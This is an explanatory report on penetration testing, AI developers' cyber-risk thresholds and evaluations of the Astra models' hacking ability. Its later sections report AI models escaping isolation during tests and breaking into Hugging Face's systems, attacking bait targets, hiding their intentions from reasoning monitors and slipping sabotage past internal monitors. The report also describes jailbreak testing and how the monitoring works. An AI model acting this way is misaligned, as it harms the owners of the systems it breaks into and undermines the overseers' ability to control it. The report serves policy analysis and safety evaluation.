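# Authorized hacking and automated defense under AI cyber thresholds

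## Penetration tests, patches and AI safety thresholds

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. AI models can now do a growing part of that work. The companies that build the most capable models also treat this skill as a possible source of catastrophe and include it in their safety frameworks. These are published policies that list the AI capabilities a developer regards as severe risks and the safeguards each requires. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers may therefore have promised to restrict a model that could help a tester with a whole job.

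### One test, from agreement to report

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. According to the guide, testers often launch real attacks on real systems with the tools and techniques that attackers commonly use.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks and infrastructure, has published accounts of several of its own security tests. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a CISA red team's attack on an unnamed critical infrastructure organization that had requested it. A red team is a group that imitates a real attacker with the target's consent. An ordinary penetration test looks mainly for weaknesses, while a red team also checks whether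 the defenders notice the intrusion and how they respond.

Before a penetration test begins, the tester and the client agree on rules and goals, and management records its approval. The central item is scope, meaning the systems, actions and times that the permission covers. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of a handbook for testers, describes scope as arguably one of the most important parts of a test and also one of the most overlooked.

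The next step is reconnaissance, which NIST calls discovery. Testers collect host names and network addresses, employees' names and contact details, and the version numbers of the target's software. They scan for open ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections. Then they compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities. A scanner does this automatically. Testers checking by hand can spot new or obscure flaws that a scanner misses, but they are much slower.

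Then the testers try to get in. CISA's team entered through a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets someone run commands on it remotely. An outside party had left the shell there after an earlier security assessment. In a different exercise, CISA's team used a known, unpatched flaw in a web server. NIST also counts phone calls as a way in, such as when a tester calls the help desk, poses as an employee and asks for a new password.

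A single web server is rarely the final target. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-326A* (2024) describes how the team moved from the server through the organization's DMZ, a buffer network between the internet and the internal systems, and then took over its domain, the group of computers and accounts that an organization manages from one place. According to the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Post Exploitation*, testers in this phase judge each machine by how sensitive its data is and how useful it would be for getting further in, and they may leave themselves a way back.

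According to CISA (2024), its team finally reached systems including a domain controller (the server that checks everyone's logins) and a human machine interface (a dashboard for industrial equipment).

In a 2022 exercise at a large organization with several sites, CISA's team encountered multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The team could not enter one sensitive business system and ran out of time on another. In August 2026 the agency published results from two more organizations. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that one stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let it continue. The testers took over the whole domain at both, but at the organization that had stopped them, they did so only after continuing the test on the assumption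 that an attacker had already got in.

Afterwards, the testers remove their traces, restore the systems and report the vulnerabilities, the methods they used and the repairs they recommend, according to Lazarus Alliance's *What Is NIST Special Publication 800-115*, a security firm's summary of the NIST guide. The leftover web shell illustrates why the clean-up matters.

If a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, had found that web shell first, it could have run the same scans, used the same shell, crossed the same buffer network and seized the same domain controller. Security analysts call such a sequence of steps a kill chain, and the gang's would match CISA's test almost step for step. The main differences are that testers have an agreement before they start and deliver a report when they finish. Testers also follow rules of engagement, the agreed list of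 what they may and may not do, so they will not lock up the files. Even so, NIST warns that a test can damage systems or knock them out of service.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, but knowing that one exists is far from enough to break in. A proof of concept does the minimum needed to show that the flaw is real, such as crashing the program with a particular input. An exploit uses the flaw to gain unauthorized control or access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, to approved customers in November 2026. It reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux but built working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's announcement. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built 166 exploits with the same research software.

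A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Attackers often don't need one, because an old flaw still works on any system where the fix hasn't been installed. CISA's team used such a flaw to get through the unpatched web server. Zero-days matter most against a hardened target, a system that its owner keeps up to date and protects with several layers of defense. An intruder usually has to combine several flaws into an exploit chain to break into one.

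In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its experts had tried this on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They used Astra, the general-purpose model from which the company made GPT-6 Cyber. When the browser opened an HTML file, Astra's chain of exploits broke out of the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a browser runs web pages, and executed commands on the computer. A second chain, in the operating system, gave an ordinary user root access, which is full control of the system.

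A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and getting one onto a user's machine takes several people. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the maker, ideally with a proof of concept. The maker's engineers reproduce the problem, write and test a fix, release it in an update and publish an advisory. Then every user or administrator has to install the update. OpenAI sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began adding fixes soon after the reports arrived. Sometimes a flaw is found by accident. While OpenAI was testing Astra on known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model found two zero-days and chained them together, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers.

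Installing a patch can be the slow part, and the delay is dangerous because once the patch is public, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maker fixed.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties a developer's duties to possible harms, which have to be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one company, even a big one, would normally fall far short of that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a lower threshold. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

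The developer begins with a threat model, a detailed account of how an AI model could cause such harm. It covers who attacks, how skilled they are, what they target and what steps they take. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to start from the worst outcomes, using past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, as a guide. It then advises them to look along the kill chain, the sequence of steps in an attack, for bottlenecks where attackers now get stuck and an AI model would help them most.

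The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Thresholds could instead be based on training compute or on risk itself. Training compute is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Risk is what everyone cares about, but it is very hard to estimate. Capability is a compromise between the two, and the Forum found it to be the most common kind of threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, both levels cover attacks that a model can carry out by itself.

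To find out whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores set in advance, and it can call in experts for longer investigations. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. It still treats the result as a lower bound. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

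OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are adequate, it can argue that these users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that the people with access will not misuse it. It must also guard against the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

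In early August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. That was enough to trigger action without a final verdict. The 2025 framework called for halting development at Critical until OpenAI had specified matching safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also revise the framework.

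Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into exploits. But its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. On September 1 the company declared Astra its first Critical model, and two days later it released the model with the extra protections listed in its *Safety overview* (2026).

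### Thresholds, usage policies and safeguards

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. When a model crosses one, the developer takes on a duty, but this alone bans nothing and changes nothing for users. A usage policy sets rules for users, such as a ban on attacking systems without permission, and the developer can enforce it by closing accounts. Safeguards are the measures that stop harmful use directly. One kind is training a model to refuse, and another is a classifier, a separate automated filter that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

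At launch, OpenAI allowed Astra to help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation, as Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A tester with a signed contract who asked for an exploit that week would therefore have been refused, even though a policy that forbids only unauthorized attacks would have permitted the request. The threshold did not depend on who was asking, since OpenAI had rated the model before its general release. A criminal who worded the same request cleverly enough to get past the filters would have received the exploit despite breaching the policy.

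On OpenAI's own set of attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. The checks can also interrupt tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review a flagged action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model through the API, the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

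Developers set these thresholds by what a model can do, and defenders need models with the same abilities. OpenAI measures ability with refusals almost entirely disabled and no particular user in mind, so a High or Critical rating doesn't show whether a user has a contract to test a system. A tester who can't turn a flaw into a working exploit will struggle to show that an intruder could get in, and a maintainer with hundreds of reported flaws wants to know which ones an attacker could really use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for this work, to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The company rated that model Critical too, and at first released it only to a select group of approved customers.

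## What the cyber thresholds say and why they cover defenders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its cybersecurity category as a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations "for cyberdefense and cyberoffense". This includes the work of testers and patch writers. Within this category, the High and Critical levels describe only intrusions and the exploits that make them possible. OpenAI does not mention in either level who is breaking in or whether the owner agreed to it.

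### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI gives two examples. The first is automating end-to-end operations, meaning whole intrusions from initial access to the final goal, against "reasonably hardened targets". The second is automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws, which presumably means flaws a real attacker could use. OpenAI introduces both with the word "including", so a model could in principle reach High another way, such as by running phishing campaigns on a huge scale.

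A model can reach this level without doing anything new. It would qualify if it ran old exploits against one reasonably well-maintained office network after another without human direction. OpenAI's stated concern is that many more attacks of the existing kind could upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

A model can reach the Critical threshold by either of two routes. The zero-day route covers a model that, with suitable tools, finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits of all severity levels for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model that did this only in a laboratory, on software its operators were authorized to test, would still count. The strategy route covers a model that devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. This route requires a complete intrusion, but the flaws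 could be old ones if something else about the attack is new, such as the way the intruder controls the captured machines.

These definitions depend heavily on the words "hardened", "reasonably" and "many", which OpenAI doesn't define. Other developers have the same problem. Several frameworks rely on the idea of best practice in security, but the Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what counts as best practice.

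OpenAI has also explained High in plainer words that don't quite match the formal definition. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a High model as one that can either write working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The zero-day criterion is close to the formal definition of Critical but lacks its breadth and autonomy. The intrusion criterion is easier to meet than the formal definition of High, since a model can assist an operator without replacing one.

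OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats both levels almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3. The framework is OpenAI's response to California's AI transparency law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its definition of cyber risk covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those that automated bug finding and exploit writing make possible. A separate category, loss of control, covers a model acting by itself in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. Permission matters in that category, because copying a client's files with the client's consent isn't theft, but it has no such role in the cyber tiers.

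### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has a single cyber level and no clause about autonomy. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability someone gains from using the model. The company measures this additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a Google model can reach the level even if a rival model is equally capable.

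Google DeepMind used to have a separate cyber level for autonomy. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), this level covered a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks, which hit whoever happens to be vulnerable, on organizations with weak security. The company reasoned that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. Another level, for uplift, covered a model that enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling. The framework's current version keeps only the uplift level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added a lower tier of "tracked"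 levels for less extreme risks, but it set none for cyber.

The Forum recorded the wording of Anthropic's and Meta's thresholds in force in January 2026. Anthropic's threshold covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as by finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Meta described outcomes instead of abilities. Its Cyber 1 was the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, with full patching and multifactor authentication. Cyber 2 was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". A third outcome concerned fraud and scams.

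These wordings repeatedly refer to autonomy, the hardness of the target, novelty and expected harm, but developers use these elements differently.

| Level | Autonomy | Hardened target | Novelty | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | In both examples | In one example, "reasonably" | No | Only in the rationale |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the flaws or the strategy | Only in the rationale |
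| Google DeepMind, cyber autonomy (2024) | Yes | No, weak targets | No | Only in the rationale |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift (2026) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (January 2026) | Optional: "enhance or automate" | No | In one example | Partly, through "destructive" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 (January 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta, Cyber 2 (January 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if defenders lose the race |

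An authorized test can satisfy every column except the last. A testing firm may leave its tool running unattended overnight, and some of its clients will have very well-protected systems. Novelty is less common in ordinary testing; CISA's red team, for example, got in through a leftover web shell. But professional zero-day hunters need novelty by definition.

Permission to hack a system changes only the expected harm, and only for the job it covers. Google DeepMind has to estimate the harm from everyone who might use the model, so the model can still reach the threshold if a few criminals could cause a disaster with it, even if most users are responsible testers.

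### Five jobs and where they fall

The thresholds describe models, so for each of these jobs the question is whether a model could do the work by itself.

A vulnerability scanner falls below every level because it doesn't exploit vulnerabilities or discover new ones. Scanners existed long before generative AI, so a model that only did a scanner's job would add little harm by Google DeepMind's measure. OpenAI's governance document would put such a model in Tier 1 at most, with help equivalent to publicly available resources.

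Suppose a testing firm gives a model a company's network addresses, tells it to reach the domain controller and lets it work alone. If the model succeeds on a reasonably well-maintained network and could do the same at many other companies, it meets OpenAI's High threshold. If the company has installed every patch and protects every login with a second factor, the model also produces the outcome in Meta's Cyber 1. The instruction is general enough for OpenAI's Critical threshold, but the model would also need a new strategy and would have to overcome stronger defenses. A model that succeeded only on neglected networks would probably meet none of these thresholds, but it would have met Google DeepMind's autonomy level from 2024.

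In a zero-day hunt through open-source code, a model that only pointed to suspicious lines wouldn't fit OpenAI's specific clauses for High or Critical, because both pair discovery with exploitation. But maintainers usually want evidence, and a model that supplies it by writing working exploits meets High if the flaws matter in practice, and Critical if it can do this across many hardened critical systems. If the researcher reports the flaws and the maintainers fix them before any attacker finds them, the outcome described in Meta's Cyber 2 hasn't happened, although the model is just as capable.

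An automatic patcher belongs to OpenAI's category because it is a cyberdefense tool, but writing a fix for a known bug doesn't meet any of the levels. Developers have a reason to build patchers that do more, because the system has to try to exploit bugs to determine which are urgent and whether a fix worked. Once it can find flaws and write working exploits for them unaided, it meets High for the same reason as the zero-day hunter.

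The levels rank models by the difficulty of what they can do, so a model that carries out a criminal intrusion can rank the same as one that carries out an authorized network test, or lower. A ransomware gang commits a serious crime when its model breaks into a small clinic through a two-year-old flaw, but the clinic is not a hardened target, and the model may not reach High. A lawful test of a large bank could require far more ability, enough to place the model above that threshold.

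### Should a threshold count defensive ability?

The argument for counting defensive use assumes that an ability is the same whoever uses it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Its later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, made the same point about finding flaws and exploiting them. The assumption holds better for some skills than for others. Exploit writing is almost entirely the same skill for attackers and defenders, but a criminal gains little from a model that writes good patches or reads server logs well.

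Evaluations, too, can only measure ability. In ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI uses, the model receives a known flaw and has to run its own code on a remote target and bring back a hidden string. The score doesn't depend on whether the target's owner gave permission. In OpenAI's expert tests, the work that helped earn Astra its Critical rating was also useful defensive research. After the browser and operating-system break-ins, the company had Astra write vulnerability reports and patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

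OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be immediate or irreparable, so a developer that waited for proof of misuse would add safeguards too late. OpenAI therefore starts preparing safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. By December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

Together, these premises make a good case for rating a model by everything it can do, including what it can do for defenders, but they don't show that every user should face the same safeguards.

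One could object that a model's ability is a poor measure of the harm it adds, which is what matters. A model might find a thousand zero-days and leave everyone safer if maintainers fixed them before criminals had comparable tools. And if similar tools were already free to download, restricting one more model would protect few people and hinder testers considerably.

Google DeepMind's level comes closest to this view, and Amazon's partly reflects it. As the Forum recorded in January 2026, Amazon counted only the uplift a model provides beyond other publicly available research and tools. OpenAI applies a similar idea when it chooses which risks to track, leaving out any harm that someone could already have caused at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

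Like any threshold based on risk, this one is hard to measure. A developer would have to guess how many criminals will use the model, what they will attack and how quickly defenders will install patches. Google DeepMind admits that its own assessments will often be partly subjective. An outsider can check a published exploit against parts of OpenAI's wording, but would have no obvious way to work out whether a model had reached Cyber uplift level 1.

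In practice, developers consider added harm later, when they choose safeguards. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, in which case its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

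The objection also loses some force because crossing a threshold doesn't by itself ban anything. Google DeepMind can release a model that has reached its cyber level if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It lists user verification among the possible safeguards and treats small, private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones. OpenAI can also base its case for releasing a model on who has access. This answers the objection well at High but less well at Critical, where OpenAI's 2025 text did call for a halt. It also doesn't help a tester whose work a safeguard has just blocked.

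### How Astra became Critical and was then released

OpenAI had no Critical models when it published that text in April 2025, and it said it expected to update the framework before it had one. For Critical cyber ability, the halt was the only instruction in the framework's table of safeguards, and OpenAI had not yet specified the standard that would end the halt.

In the summer of 2026, during internal cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models other than Astra got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems. Soon afterwards, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra.

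It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of the model's files and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI described the monitoring in more detail on August 18. Staff were supposed to stop the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the stricter environments, and the largest planned training run was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework OpenAI had promised to revise dated from 2023.

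The big run restarted on August 28, four days before OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating.

The evidence fits the zero-day route better than the strategy route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the experts who ran the browser and operating-system tests supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the tested build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

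Whether that amounts to "many" hardened critical systems is a judgment call. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra also exploited zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, which seems right given the doubt and the harm that underrating it could cause.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

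OpenAI argues that it met the condition for continuing both development and release. For development, it cites encrypted model files, stricter access controls, monitoring that can page a person to stop a job, and alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. For release, it cites training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers, action against suspicious accounts, restricted access for advanced security work, and a monitor that looks for unauthorized actions by the model itself. OpenAI's leadership decided that these protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

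Whether OpenAI followed its own text depends partly on when the halt clause took effect. If it took effect on September 1, when the company made its formal finding, the safeguards were largely in place. If it took effect on August 7, OpenAI didn't fully halt, because it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI says in its governance document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which gives some support to the earlier date. But the clause required OpenAI only to specify a standard, and the company could argue that the August controls did so.

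OpenAI's September announcement sets two goals for safeguards but gives no failure rate for either. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, and they must rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions the model takes by itself. The standard for High has the same requirement to reduce risk sufficiently, which the newsletter AI Lab Watch called "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, because any level of danger would require that. The criticism applies at least as well to the standard for Critical.

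OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards work is mixed. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new ones that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. In tests with bait targets modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the bait, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to in 56% of runs without production safeguards. But Astra was also better than Sol at keeping its intentions out of the written reasoning that some monitors read. When testers ordered Astra to attack the bait, monitors that could also see its actions caught every successful attack. In other tests, it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

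OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's protections at each stage, from sandboxes during research to defenses against misuse after release. OpenAI's September goals are to stop "malicious actors" from doing these things, whereas its Critical threshold covers anyone. Unlike the rating, the safeguards therefore have to distinguish a criminal from a tester who may send the model the same request.

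## Automated penetration testing and how far it reaches

A language model by itself only produces text. To test a network, it needs software that runs its commands on a computer and returns the output, so that the model can choose the next command. Researchers call this software a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together an agent. A good scaffold can matter as much as a good model, so a test of "AI hacking" usually measures both.

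### How an autonomous tester works

A simple loop of command and output is enough for a short task, but a penetration test can involve thousands of machines and soon produces more output than a model can usefully hold in its working memory. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARTEMIS, a scaffold for long tests. A supervising model plans the work, keeps a task list and notes, and assigns separate jobs to other agents, for which ARTEMIS writes tailored instructions. When a session gets long, ARTEMIS summarizes the progress, clears the model's working memory and continues from the summary.

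The agents can work in parallel. In the study, ARTEMIS had up to eight running at once, though the average was just under three.

Models also report flaws that aren't there, so ARTEMIS has a triage step that checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible. Exploiting a flaw is a stricter check. MindFort, a company that sells automated application testing, advertises that its agents confirm each vulnerability "with a working exploit rather than a scanner guess" and then propose a fix. A safeguard that stops a model from writing exploits would also remove the best way to identify its false alarms.

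A person sets the scope before testing starts. Lin and colleagues told every agent which networks it could test, and none went outside them. A researcher watched the agents the whole time and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network for problems.

### Where people intervene in commercial products

With a commercial product, the customer chooses what to test and decides what to do about the findings. MindFort, for example, delivers its fixes as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the customer's programmers can accept or reject.

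XBOW, another company with an autonomous tester, used it in 2025 on HackerOne, a platform where organizations pay outsiders to report flaws. XBOW announced that the tester had reached first place on HackerOne's American leaderboard after about a thousand reports. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The ranking is good evidence that the tester finds real flaws in live software, but it rewards a large number of separate reports. It doesn't measure whether the tester can move from machine to machine to reach a goal deep inside a network.

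Having a client agree the scope and read the final report doesn't keep the underlying model below OpenAI's High threshold, because an operation is end-to-end if nobody has to direct its individual steps. Requiring an employee's approval changes little if the employee only gives permission, since someone else could run the same model without that requirement. But if the employee has to tell the agent where to look next or repair its broken exploit, the employee is supplying an ability the model lacks, and the product's results overstate what the model can do alone.

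A product's narrow scope is a better reason to doubt that it performs whole operations. A tool that proves a flaw in one web application and then stops hasn't carried an intrusion through to its goal. The model behind it could still meet OpenAI's High threshold through OpenAI's other example, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

Attackers can also use these tools without the oversight. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including attacks that use agent frameworks designed for red teams. The attackers often run these frameworks on cheap open models. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

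### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Most tests of AI hacking use puzzles or copies of old flaws. Lin and colleagues instead compared agents with people on a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. One of the agents, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

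They scored each participant by adding up two numbers for every valid vulnerability:

S = Σ (TC + W)

W is the severity weight, which runs from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. TC is technical complexity. If the participant exploited the flaw, TC is the difficulty of detecting it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant only confirmed that the flaw existed, TC is the difficulty of detecting it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. This scoring rewards hard exploits, whereas an ordinary penetration test favors easy ones.

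The better of two ARTEMIS configurations, which used a mix of models from several developers, came second overall with 95.2 points. The best human scored 111.4 and the next best human 90.0. The choice of formula made little difference to ARTEMIS's rank, which would have been second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

The other configuration used only GPT-5. It also submitted 11 findings but scored 53.2, partly because only 55% of them were valid, compared with 82% for the mixed configuration. Most of the professionals had no invalid findings. The agents also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface.

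GPT-5's results indicate how much the scaffold contributes. The model beat five of the ten professionals inside ARTEMIS, two in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and none in an older research scaffold called CyAgent. But on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, it scored only slightly higher with ARTEMIS than with CyAgent (48.6% against 45.9%). ARTEMIS helped GPT-5 keep going in a large, messy environment but gave it no new security knowledge. Two other scaffolds, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the job, although the same models accepted it inside ARTEMIS.

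The study was a short test at one university, and the winning professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before it began. The university's IT staff knew about the agents and approved actions that its defenses flagged, so nobody was trying to keep the agents out. The study tested models from 2025 and is still the most realistic comparison of people and agents here.

### Simulated networks

Newer models have mostly been tested on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a test can't harm anyone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted way in, in April 2026. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model completed this range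 in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight-month doubling time it had estimated in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

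The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

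GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 as the successor to Astra, solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

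The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately.

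### Real software in FrontierCyber and ExploitGym

Security puzzles no longer separate the best models very well. Scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The answers to older tests may also be in the models' training data.

Irregular, the outside lab that had tested Astra for OpenAI, built a benchmark around real phones, databases, browsers and other systems. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that each challenge fixes the model's starting position, tools, budget and goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. The model must retrieve a hidden value to prove that it succeeded, so a plausible report isn't enough. Some challenges use old software with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they don't test a model's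 ability to discover flaws.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, because nobody knows in advance how to solve them. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the predictions are rough.

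Astra found and exploited new flaws along the way. One let it run its own code on a widely used database server. Another let a phone app alter text messages that it had permission only to read. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

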